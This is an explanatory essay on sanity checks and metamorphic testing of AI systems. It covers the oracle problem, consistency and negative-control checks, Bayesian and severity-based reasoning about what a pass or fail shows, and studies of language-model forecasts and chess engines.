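# What passing or failing a sanity check tells an expert about an AI system

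## What a sanity check is

A sanity check is an automated test of whether an AI system's outputs meet a condition that correct outputs would have to meet. Whoever runs it does not need to know the correct output. Suppose that, before the 2026 football World Cup, a forecasting system gave a 50% chance to "Argentina wins the World Cup" and a 40% chance to "Argentina survives the group stage", the tournament's opening round. Argentina cannot win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so the chance of surviving must be at least as high as the chance of winning. At least one forecast was therefore wrong, and anybody could have seen that before the first match. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which studies how to test AI systems on questions humans cannot answer, gives the example adapted here.

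Argentina lost the final to Spain, 1–0 after extra time, according to FIFA's *Spain complete unprecedented global double* (2026). That is little evidence about whether the 50% was right, since a team with an even chance of the title misses it half the time. The clash between the two numbers was visible without any result, but it didn't show which number to change. Raising the 40% to 95% or cutting the 50% to 15% would have removed the clash, although the second change gives the defending champions only a 40% chance of getting past the opening round, which looks far too low.

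Experts use sanity checks when the right answer is unknown, as with a forecast, or would take too much work to establish, as with a long statistical analysis. They want to know whether to rely on the system. A sanity check shows only whether some condition held, so deciding from the result whether to rely on the system takes some care.

People also use the phrase more loosely. Reiter, in *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, recommends that researchers spend an hour or two looking by eye through their data, their model's outputs and their evaluation results for anything strange. This is good advice, but unlike an automated test, such an inspection has no stated pass condition or error rate from which to calculate how much evidence its result provides.

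### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires a procedure for deciding whether its output is right. Software engineers call this procedure a test oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace to a 1978 work by William Howden. The ideal oracle is ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the system. Barr and colleagues define ground truth as an oracle that always gives the right answer, and concede that nobody has one except in trivial cases. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour without such an oracle.

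In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner describes an oracle as a tool that helps a person decide whether a program passed a test. Testers have to work with imperfect oracles, which can lead them to believe that a program passed when it did something wrong (a missed error) or that it failed when it behaved properly (a false alarm).

Language models make the problem worse. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, notes that their outputs are open-ended and sensitive to context, that one input may have several valid responses, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Human labellers may not even agree on what a correct response looks like. A team that builds on a pre-trained model also usually has no labelled data for testing, because it never had to assemble any for training.

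Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, pointed out that testers seldom have a usable oracle in practice. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, agreed and proposed a way around the problem. Testers studied the test cases that exposed an error and usually ignored those whose output looked fine. The paper proposed assuming that the program still contained an error and using the ignored cases to build new ones.

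Their best example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that the returned route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the shortest distance from $y$ to $x$, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the distances. (The routes themselves may differ if there is a tie.) Another test picks a point $v$ on the returned route and checks that the distance from $x$ to $v$ plus the distance from $v$ to $y$ equals the original distance. Chen and colleagues wrote out a faulty version of the program, which overwrote the best distance so far when it should have kept the smaller of the old and the new. For one pair of points, running the query backwards exposes the fault without anyone having to work out the true distance. They named the method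 metamorphic testing because each new test case evolves from an old one.

### The general form

Fluri and colleagues put the idea into a form that covers far more than routes. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the true answers to them, which nobody need know. The tester looks for a relation $P$ among inputs and a relation $Q$ among answers such that

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

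If the system $f$ always gave the true answer, its outputs would satisfy $Q$. So the tester picks inputs for which $P$ holds, runs the system on them, and checks whether $Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$ holds. The World Cup example has two inputs. $P$ is "the first event cannot happen unless the second does", $Q$ is $y_1 \le y_2$, and the outputs 0.5 and 0.4 violate $Q$.

A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation, and a case in which the outputs break it is called a violation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, stress that the relation has to be a necessary condition of correct behaviour, so that a correct system cannot violate it. Their survey also explains that in most such tests, the tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the system on both and compares the outputs. Sometimes the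 follow-up input depends on the first output, as when the tester picks a point on the route the program just returned.

This kind of check is attractive largely because it saves labour. A person has to think of the relation only once, and a computer can then apply it to as many inputs as it can generate. Terragni's group reviewed 1,024 papers on language processing and extracted 191 relations for 24 tasks. It then used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models, without labelling any answers.

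Every correct output satisfies $Q$, but wrong outputs can satisfy it too. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts everything that is correct, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. In these terms, a valid sanity check is complete but hardly ever sound. The terms are easy to confuse across the two fields, because Fluri and colleagues use "soundness" to mean that every violation is a real bug, which software engineers call completeness.

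### Four kinds of check

An invariance check changes the input in a way that should leave the output the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) took tweets addressed to airlines and swapped the place names, such as Cuba for Canada or San Jose for Denver. Whether a tweet is a complaint or a compliment should not depend on the destination. Google's commercial sentiment model, which they tested in late 2019, failed 20.8% of these tests. It is hard to find a change that really is neutral. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which should both be labeled positive. This pair works for a system with three labels, but not for one that gives one to five stars, because "excellent" should earn more stars than "good".

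The World Cup example belongs to a wider category of checks for logical or directional consistency. In these checks, the outputs may differ, but they must satisfy a logical relation or move only in a certain direction. For example, the probability that women will hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035 and the probability that they will hold half or fewer must sum to one. Forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record must not get slower as the year gets later. Fluri and colleagues test both of these conditions, along with a more demanding one based on Bayes' rule, which requires the answers to four questions about two events $A$ and $B$ to satisfy $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues added a phrase such as "You are lame." to the end of a tweet and counted a failure if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. The Google model failed 34.6% of the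 time.

Both of these families are consistency checks, which test whether several outputs can all be right together. A system that always returned the same answer would pass many of them. A negative control removes the information needed for an answer, so a sound system should stop giving that answer. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, apply this test to AI agents that analyse data. They shuffle each column of a dataset separately, which should remove any relationship between the columns. The tester therefore knows the right response to the shuffled data, even without knowing the right answer for the real data. They add this test because an agent could be perfectly consistent and still be biased.

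Checking conformity to a known rule of the domain can involve just one output, the case $n = 1$ in the formula. For example, every leg of a proposed route must be a link that exists in the network. If a system reads a company's balance sheet from a scanned page, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and a misread digit will usually break that equality. The kinds of check can overlap. The world-record test could also go here, since it depends on knowing what a record is, but the choice matters little.

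### Comparison with labels and with proofs

Unlike a consistency check, a comparison with ground truth shows whether a particular output is right, provided the label is reliable. Some labels are not. Reiter recalls that around 10% of MMLU, a widely used benchmark for language models, was wrong.

A formal proof check can also settle whether an answer is correct, and it needs no label. The system writes its argument in a formal language, and a separate program checks every step. If every step passes, the stated claim follows from the stated assumptions, even if the system that wrote the proof is unreliable. The expert still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the intended claim and whether the assumptions are true. Most questions people ask AI systems, such as who will win, what a scan shows, or whether some data support a conclusion, have no formal statement to prove.

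A few conditions are stronger than a sanity check but weaker than a proof that a program is correct. Chen and colleagues consider a program that solves a system of linear equations, $Ax = b$. Substituting the program's answer into the equations shows whether it is a solution, because satisfying them is both necessary and sufficient. They still test the program further when the answer passes, because one correct answer does not show that the program is correct.

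### Three things an expert may be asked to trust

Trusting one output is different from trusting the system's average performance on a task or trusting the system in a particular use, and evidence about one can be nearly worthless for another. The 1998 report gives the example of a program that looks up numbers in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, with a coding error that makes it skip an element whenever it moves to the right. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly finds 25 at position six but reports that its neighbours, 18 and 40, are not in the list. Those two failures show that the program can't be relied on in general, but its answer for 25 is still correct.

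A system with an excellent average can also make gross individual errors. Fluri and colleagues found that chess engines that play better than any human occasionally give very different evaluations to equivalent positions. Averages don't show which errors a system makes, either. Ribeiro and colleagues examined two language models trained to recognise duplicate questions on a website, BERT and RoBERTa, whose accuracies were 91.1% and 91.3%. The researchers then generated pairs of questions that differed only in asking about someone's life before or after becoming, say, an agent. BERT failed on every pair and RoBERTa on none.

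Whether that matters depends on how the model will be used, so trust in a particular use needs separate evidence. Terragni observes that existing benchmarks rarely match the setting where a system is used, so a good average score may be for a task that nobody in the organisation performs. The same goes for sanity checks, as the sentiment model that failed a fifth of the place-name tests shows. An analyst who sees conflicting labels on a pair of tweets knows that at least one label is wrong, but not which. If she only wants the monthly total of complaints, the errors may largely cancel out, though she cannot tell from the failure rate alone whether they do. If she wants to compare complaints between airports, the model is responding to what she is comparing, and she should not use it for that until somebody has measured how far the place names shift the results.

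## How far a pass or a fail should change an expert's confidence

Before running a check, an expert usually has some idea of how likely the output is to be right, perhaps from the system's record on similar work. How far the result should change that estimate depends on how often right outputs pass the check and how often wrong outputs pass it. The expert can estimate both rates from labelled cases, and updating the estimate is then a short calculation.

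### The odds formula

Write $R$ for "the output is right" and $W$ for "the output is wrong". Bayes' rule gives the probability of each after a pass:

$$P(R \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\text{pass})}, \qquad P(W \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(\text{pass})}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(\text{pass})$ and leaves

$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{pass})}{P(W \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid R)}{P(\text{pass} \mid W)}.$$

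After a pass, the odds that the output is right equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a right output passes divided by the probability that a wrong one passes. The formula for a fail is the same, with "fails" in place of "passes".

Suppose a system gets 800 of 1,000 outputs right, and 95% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones pass a check. Then 760 right outputs and 80 wrong ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that an output is right from 80% to 760/840, or 90.5%. Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.40 or about 2.4, which raises them from 4:1 to 9.5:1. Of the 160 outputs that fail, 40 are right, so a fail lowers the probability from 80% to 25%.

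If right and wrong outputs pass a check equally often, the likelihood ratio is one, and the result should not change the expert's odds that an output is right. This is true even of a strict check. If nine in ten right outputs fail and so do nine in ten wrong ones, the result is no evidence about whether a particular output is right.

An expert who knows only how often wrong outputs pass can still use the formula to limit how much a pass should raise her confidence. At most all the right outputs can pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass cannot exceed $1/P(\text{pass} \mid W)$. If half of the wrong outputs pass, a pass can at most double the odds that an output is right. Her confidence before the check must also equal the average of her confidence after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how often each result occurs. So if almost every output passes, a pass can't raise her confidence much,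 though a fail may lower it a great deal.

### Half a million tests with known answers

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes in full the experiment by Terragni's group with 36 metamorphic relations. The researchers ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, covering four tasks. These were answering questions about a passage, sentiment analysis, natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and relation extraction (naming the relationship between two people or things in a text). The inputs came from labelled datasets, and for each test the researchers also recorded whether the source output, the answer to the unaltered input, matched the label, so anyone can work out how informative the checks were.

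The check passed with a correct source output in about 53% of the tests and with an incorrect one in 27%. It failed with a correct source output in 11% and with an incorrect one in 10%. These shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The percentages in the next few paragraphs are calculated from rounded shares like these, and Cho and colleagues did not publish them.

Of the 101 source outputs, 64 were correct, or about 63%. Among the 80 that passed, 53 were correct (66%), and among the 21 that failed, 11 were correct (52%). A pass therefore raised the chance that an output was correct by three percentage points, and an output that failed was still more likely to be right than wrong. The likelihood ratio of a pass was only 1.14, because 83% of the correct outputs passed and so did 73% of the incorrect ones.

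Even this small effect mostly disappears when the same sum is done for each task separately:

| Task | Correct before the check | Correct after a pass | Correct after a fail | Correct outputs that pass | Incorrect outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 76% | 76% | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| Language inference | 71% | 72% | 68% | 82% | 79% |
| Sentiment analysis | 82% | 82% | 81% | 73% | 72% |
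| Relation extraction | 13% | 14% | 12% | 69% | 66% |
| All tests | 63% | 66% | 52% | 83% | 73% |

The figures after a fail rest on small shares, so rounding could shift them by a few points in either direction. Still, no single task shows a drop close to the one from 63% to 52%, which comes largely from mixing easy and hard tasks. Relation extraction has by far the fewest correct outputs and also the most failed checks. When the tasks are pooled, a failed check therefore makes it more likely that the case is relation extraction, where most outputs are wrong. An expert already knows which task she set, so she learns nothing new from this part of the drop.

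A strict check can carry no information about whether an output is correct. About a quarter of the sentiment analysis tests failed, but correct and incorrect source outputs passed at practically the same rate. A pass is also uninformative when almost every test passes. One relation for language inference required that two statements that both follow from the same text not contradict each other. Almost none of its 3,013 tests failed, although about 27% of the source outputs were wrong.

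The pooled figures also depend on the weighting. The published shares seem to be an average of the paper's breakdowns by relation, task and model. Weighting the four tasks by their number of tests instead gives 67% before the check, 69% after a pass and 60% after a fail, so the effect is even smaller.

This should be read with caution because the labels cover only the source output, while the check covers a pair of outputs, so the fault may be in the other one. In one test, GPT-4 correctly judged that a text gave no evidence that a man was performing (he could have been playing at home). After a paraphrase, it answered that the text did imply he was performing. The check found a real fault, but the source output was right. Cho and colleagues therefore warn that the two kinds of result are not directly comparable. The table measures how informative a result is about the source output, which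 is what matters to someone about to use that output, but it understates how useful the checks are for finding bugs.

The 13% for relation extraction is also partly an artefact. The dataset lists several valid relations for many pairs, and the researchers picked one at random as the label, so a model could give a good answer and still be marked wrong. Finally, the models are old (the version of GPT-4 dates from late 2023), and a newer system may make different errors.

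### False alarms and repeated runs

Some violations were not faults. The three authors divided 967 violations among themselves (937 according to the paper's introduction and Terragni's later column), judged them by hand, and classed 62% as real faults. Since they drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, a relation with a handful of violations counted as much as one with thousands, so the share among all violations may be higher or lower. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) report in *LLMORPH*, a paper about the testing tool, that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

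The most common cause of false alarms was a bad alteration of the input. One relation introduces a misspelling that should not change the answer, but the program turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which a reader might reasonably fail to understand. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The program used a language model to score how similar two answers were, and counted them as equivalent if they scored above 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because "unknown" and a differently worded admission of ignorance were not scored as equivalent. In relation extraction, 24% arose because more than one answer was correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

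An expert might naturally rerun a failed test and take it more seriously if it fails again. The researchers repeated each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times with exactly the same inputs. Of these tests, 62% failed in most of the ten runs (coincidentally the same figure as in the audit) and 28% failed in all ten, so the violations were not just random noise.

But persistence did not separate real faults from false alarms. Among the violations judged by hand, 21% of the real faults failed all ten times, and so did 23% of the false alarms. The likelihood ratio for a real fault against a false alarm is therefore 0.9, so ten failures out of ten are no evidence of a real fault. Among false alarms caused by a bad alteration, the share was 46%, which makes sense because a garbled question stays garbled on every run. Repeated failure is therefore evidence for that kind of false alarm over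 a real fault.

### Newer models and other checks

Several studies from 2026 allow the same calculation, and some of them are kinder to the checks. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from financial exams and on calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, for example by paraphrasing it or reordering the options, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the answers agreed. Taking a score of at least 0.8 as a pass, their 23,170 observations divide up as follows:

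| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Fail | 1,577 | 801 |

The models were right 91.3% of the time before the check, 94.2% after a pass and 66.3% after a fail. A pass multiplied the odds of being right by 1.54, and a fail cut them to less than a fifth of their earlier value. A fail should therefore change an expert's confidence more than a pass, as one would expect when nine in ten outputs pass.

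Mixing easy and hard datasets cannot explain this result, because the error rate is between 8% and 9% in all four. These rates can be worked out from the paper, which gives the number of errors that passed in each dataset and their share of all observations there. The share of errors that pass does differ. It is 48% in the easier of two sets of questions for chartered financial analysts and 83% in the table calculations. By the ceiling formula, a pass can at best double the odds that an answer is correct in the analyst set and multiply them by 1.2 in the table calculations. For the table calculations, a pass would raise the probability of a correct answer from 91% to no more than about 92.4%, even if every correct answer passed. The observations all come from 800 questions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of observations from separate questions would.

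Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used competition mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Fifty-three students put each question to a model 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed on it. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, instructed to reason step by step, the figures were 58% and 72%. A pass, meaning at least 80% agreement, therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for GPT-4.1 and 1.9 for GPT-4.1 mini. A pass by the larger model was weaker evidence because that model passed far more often without being more accurate.

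The task matters as well as the model. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) measured how well agreement across paraphrases separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over 16 models, it was 0.84 for arithmetic word problems and 0.55 for high-school statistics. An expert who validated the paraphrase check on the word problems and then used it on the statistics questions would have learned almost nothing about whether an answer was right.

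How much a result should change an expert's confidence also depends on what the check compares. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions that required searching through several documents, running each model ten times per question. A model passed the first check on a question if its ten runs took at most two different sequences of actions, and failed if they took four or more. Excluding questions with three sequences, this check was most informative for Gemini 3 Pro, which was right on 70% of questions overall, 85% of those where it passed and 42% of those where it failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 83%, 87% and 66%. Another check was whether three runs gave the same answer. With this check, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 74% to 87%, but Gemini's rose only from 72% to 73%.

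Mehta then sorted the questions by difficulty, and most of the gap in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent cases disappeared, as it did in Cho and colleagues' figures. On easy questions, the gap fell from 45 points to 17 for Gemini and from 26 points to zero for Claude. But Mehta set the difficulty levels from the same four models' scores, so the sorting already used some of the information that the check was supposed to provide.

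I think the two cases call for different treatment, though.

An expert should start from the base rate for the narrowest group of cases she can recognise before running the check. She knows whether she asked for sentiment analysis or relation extraction, so she should use at least that task's base rate, and she learns nothing from a check that only helps to tell the tasks apart. But she usually doesn't know which questions will be hard for the model, so she learns something new from a check that identifies them, even if it would add little for someone who already had a list of them.

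If a system is very accurate, a fail may barely lower the chance that its original answer was right. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) put logic questions to GPT-5.4-mini in several equivalent forms. The model got 98.9% of the original questions right but was consistent across the reformulations in only 60.3% of cases. Even if all its wrong original answers were among the inconsistent cases, they would make up less than 3% of those cases. A fail would then lower the chance that the original answer was right from 98.9% to about 97%.

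### When a pass should change what the expert does

A higher probability is only useful if it changes a decision, and the usual decision is whether an expert should review the output before anyone relies on it. Let $c_{\text{review}}$ be the cost of a review and $c_{\text{error}}$ the cost of an error that nobody catches. Skipping the review costs $P(W) \times c_{\text{error}}$ on average, so it is the cheaper choice only if

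$$P(W \mid \text{result}) < \frac{c_{\text{review}}}{c_{\text{error}}}.$$

A pass matters when it lowers the chance of error below the level that justifies a review. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, the chance of error was 8.7% before the check, 5.8% after a pass and 33.7% after a fail. If a review costs $30 and an error costs $400, a review is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 7.5%. Without the check, the expert should review everything, at a cost of $30,000 per 1,000 outputs. With it, she can review only the outputs that fail, about 103 of them, and accept about 52 errors among the rest, for a total of about $24,000.

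If an error costs $1,000, the threshold for review falls to 3% and she should review every output, even those that pass. If an error costs $200, the threshold is 15% and she would have skipped the review anyway, so only a fail changes what she does. A pass changes her decision only when an error costs between about 11.5 and 17 times as much as a review. For the pooled figures from Cho and colleagues, the range is about 2.7 to 3 times, and few real cases will fall within it.

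The rule assumes that a reviewer finds every error. If she finds only 80% of them, a review is worth less, and the threshold in the first example rises from 7.5% to 9.4%. She should then skip the review even without a pass and use the check only to find failures.

Mehta's paper uses a related quantity, the selective risk: the share of errors among the outputs that pass a check. A stricter check usually lowers this risk but passes fewer outputs. Three runs of GPT-5 agreed on 55% of the questions, and the shared answer was right 88.1% of the time, a risk of 11.9%. Five runs agreed on 48% of the questions, and the shared answer was right 90.2% of the time, a risk of 9.8%. If an expert considers one error as bad as ten reviews, reviewing an answer is worthwhile only when the risk is above 10%. That expert would review answers on which three runs agreed but accept those on which five did. The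 extra runs are cheap compared with an expert's time, since Mehta puts three runs at 3 to 15 cents per question.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. She calls such a test severe. Severity resembles statistical power, the probability that a test rejects a false hypothesis, but *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) notes that the two are not identical. Power is a property of a test before anyone runs it, whereas severity also depends on the result and on the particular claim someone draws from it.

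*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) describes an audit for which the severity is easy to calculate. An auditor takes a document that makes $n$ claims, picks $b$ of them at random, and passes the document if the evidence supports all of those. If $f$ of the claims are false or unsupported, the document passes with probability

$$\binom{n-f}{b} \bigg/ \binom{n}{b}.$$

If an auditor checks three claims, a document with one bad claim among 80 passes 96% of the time, while a document with five bad claims among ten passes 8% of the time. In both cases, an auditor reporting a pass would say that they checked three claims and found no problem. If half of all documents are sound and the rest have the stated number of bad claims, a pass raises the chance that the document is sound to 51% in the first case and 92% in the second.

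Here severity and the Bayesian account largely agree. A sound document always passes, so the likelihood ratio is one divided by the probability that a flawed one passes, and a severe test is one where that probability is small. The two differ in how they treat base rates. Suppose every right output passes a check and only 5% of wrong ones do. The test is severe whatever the system's record. But a pass raises the probability that an output is right to 99.4% if the system is right 90% of the time, and only to 69% if it is right 10% of the time. The decision rule needs those probabilities, and severity alone does not provide them.

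A pass can be weak evidence even when a check catches most wrong outputs, if the check also rejects many right ones. If 10% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones pass, the check catches 95% of wrong outputs, but a pass only doubles the odds that an output is right.

*Error and Inference* (2011), a Bayesian's response to a book of the same name by Mayo and others, objects that the words "had the claim been false" make the criterion depend on what one assumes would happen in that case. This matters in the audit because the auditor does not know how many bad claims a flawed document contains, and the chance of catching it may be 4% or 92%. A Bayesian averages over the possibilities, weighting each by how common it is, and so needs to know those frequencies. Mayo instead asks which claims the test did probe severely. If the auditor checks three of ten claims and finds all three good, that is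 strong evidence against the document being half wrong but weak evidence that it contains no error.

An expert without a reliable base rate will often find the second approach more practical. She can ask what kind of mistake the check would probably have exposed, and limit her conclusion to that kind. Mayo held that experimental results support only local claims tied to a specific context, according to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024). Agreement across paraphrases may be a severe test of whether an answer depends on the wording, but it was not a severe test of whether the answers to the financial questions were right, because 60% of the wrong ones passed.

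## What a failed check proves

A failed check can prove that a system gave a wrong answer even when nobody knows the right one. With $P$ and $Q$ again standing for the relations among inputs and among answers, the proof has four premises:

1. Whenever inputs satisfy $P$, the true answers to them satisfy $Q$.
2. The inputs in this test satisfy $P$.
3. The tester read and compared the outputs correctly.
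4. On that comparison, the outputs break $Q$.

It follows that at least one of the outputs is wrong, however accurate the system usually is.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which examines whether language models can do Bayesian inference, contains a simple example of a failed check. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass, in eastern Ukraine, at the end of October 2026. In a separate chat, it gave an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%. Whoever controls 75% of a region also controls 70% of it, so at least one forecast is wrong.

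Even people who doubt that a one-off event has a true probability should object to these forecasts. Suppose Gemini had to bet at its own odds. A bettor could sell it a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if Russia holds at least 75%, and buy from it a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if Russia holds at least 70%. Whenever she has to pay out on the first ticket, she collects the same amount on the second, so she always ends up at least 20 cents ahead. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

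The size of a violation also shows how large the error must be. If two answers $a$ and $b$ should both equal an unknown true value $y$, then

$$|a-b| \;\le\; |a-y| + |b-y|,$$

so at least one answer is off by half the gap or more. A similar argument covers the Donbass forecasts. They are 20 points apart in the wrong direction, so at least one is off by ten points or more.

As with the World Cup forecasts, the proof does not show which output is wrong, and both may be. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event and, in separate calls, for the numbers needed to calculate it. For example, a model might have to judge whether a claim is true from a source's reports, after inferring from the source's track record how careful it is. The direct answer should match the calculated figure, and Potash knew the true probability. Where the two disagreed badly,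 the calculated figure was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller error on average. An expert therefore can't assume that the output that is more accurate for one model will be more accurate for another.

Making inconsistent forecasts consistent does not show which of them were wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) adjusted forecasts from GPT-5.1 with access to news searches to a nearby set that obeyed the rules of probability. This removed every violation but improved the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecasts, by only 2.8%. Asking a language model that had not been trained for the task to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but made the score 4.0% worse.

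### When the fault is in the test

A violation proves an error in the system only if the rule is true, the inputs fit it, and the tester compared the outputs correctly. In the audit by Cho and colleagues, 38% of the violations were false alarms.

Even careful researchers write test inputs that do not fit the rule. In one forecasting test by Fluri and colleagues, the original question was whether armed conflict between the United States and China would lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050. In one of the three paraphrases, "deaths" became "casualties", which usually include the wounded, so a perfect forecaster could give that version a higher probability. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge they may have missed some bad ones.

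Chess engines pose a similar problem. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated an earlier study of Stockfish and had to filter out randomly generated positions that cannot occur in chess, such as ones with both kings in check. Stockfish crashed on some of these and evaluated others. An impossible position has no true evaluation, so two different scores for it do not prove that the engine made an error.

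Comparison errors can be more basic. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero scores a position from the point of view of the player to move, so the correct score changes sign after a move. A tester who expected it to stay the same would find violations in almost every position where one side is ahead.

A language model's result can depend on how the tester obtains its probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B about statements and their negations, whose probabilities must sum to one. The sum was off by an average of 0.293 when the researchers took the probabilities from the model's first output token, and by 0.122 when the model stated them in words. The model was inconsistent under both methods, but each figure reflects the method as well as the model.

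A wrong output may still come from sound judgment. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes interpreted a negated question correctly but then reported the probability of the original event. This was a real failure, because a user would have received the wrong number, but it is poor evidence about the model's knowledge of world affairs.

### Hard rules and expectations

A hard relation holds by logic or by the rules of a game, so true answers can never break it. For example, if a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who should win. Other relations are expectations that usually hold. Replacing a word with a synonym usually leaves the sentiment of a review unchanged, but calling a hotel "cheap" may be more negative than calling it "inexpensive".

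Breaking a rule is evidence of an error, and the evidence is stronger the less often true answers break that rule. Suppose true answers break it in 5% of tests and a system's outputs break it in 20%. Violations in which every output is right can make up at most 5% of all tests, so at least three-quarters of the violations contain an error. If a better system breaks the rule in only 6% of tests, the guaranteed share falls to one-sixth. The rule therefore becomes less useful for finding errors as systems improve, unless somebody inspects the violations. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues mainly used hard relations, which true answers always satisfy, but they expect testers of better systems to need looser rules and a person or a trusted model to vet the results.

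Some rules allow small deviations. An engine's evaluation should stay about the same after it plays the move it considers best, but it can legitimately change a little because less of the game remains uncertain. Fluri and colleagues put this change at around $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of single moves left, and did not count differences that small as failures.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation*, tested whether language models give the same evaluation after a left–right reflection of the board. In 349 of the 500 pairs, a player could still have the right to castle in the original position but not in the reflection, so the correct evaluations need not be equal. The researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) of each other, and counted a language model as inconsistent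 only if its scores differed by more than 300 centipawns.

### Random variation and tolerance

A language model's answers can vary between runs, so a clash may not be caused by the tester's change to the input, although at least one of the answers is still wrong. To reduce this variation, Fluri and colleagues asked each question three or six times and took the median. As a control, they also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times instead of four paraphrases. About 6% of the control tests had answers more than 0.2 apart, compared with about 30% of the paraphrase tests, so randomness could account for about a fifth of these large violations.

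Potash separated the two sources of inconsistency more precisely. He asked some questions in three wordings and measured the gap between a model's direct answer and the one calculated from its other answers. For question $i$, let $\bar r_i$ be the average gap over the three wordings, and let $\hat\sigma^2$ be the variance due to wording. An average of three still contains a third of that variance, so the estimate of the squared gap that persists is

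$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar r_i^{\,2} \;-\; \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}.$$

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, or about six percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Gemini's persistent gap was 0.28 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40), while GLM's was 0.11 (95% interval 0 to 0.25). The intervals overlap, so the comparison is uncertain, but the estimates suggest that averaging several answers would help more with GLM than with Gemini, whose answers tended to clash in the same direction each time.

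Numerical outputs also need a tolerance, because small differences rarely matter and rounding alone can produce them. GPT-4, for example, tended to answer in multiples of 5%. An expert can use the inequality above to choose the tolerance. If she accepts errors of up to five points, she can count two answers as inconsistent only when they differ by more than ten. Every violation of a hard relation then proves that at least one answer is off by more than five points.

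The tolerance a check allows can change which system looks better. A model's stated probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to one. In *Beyond Calibration*, Qwen's sums were off by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for a model called Jev. But Qwen's violations were larger, and its average miss was about twice Jev's.

Small score differences can also change results near the threshold. The earlier Stockfish study found four violations in a 2021 world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi. Martin and colleagues obtained nearly identical scores but found one violation, because small differences had moved scores across the threshold. They found no violations with the next version of Stockfish.

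### Leela's inconsistent evaluations

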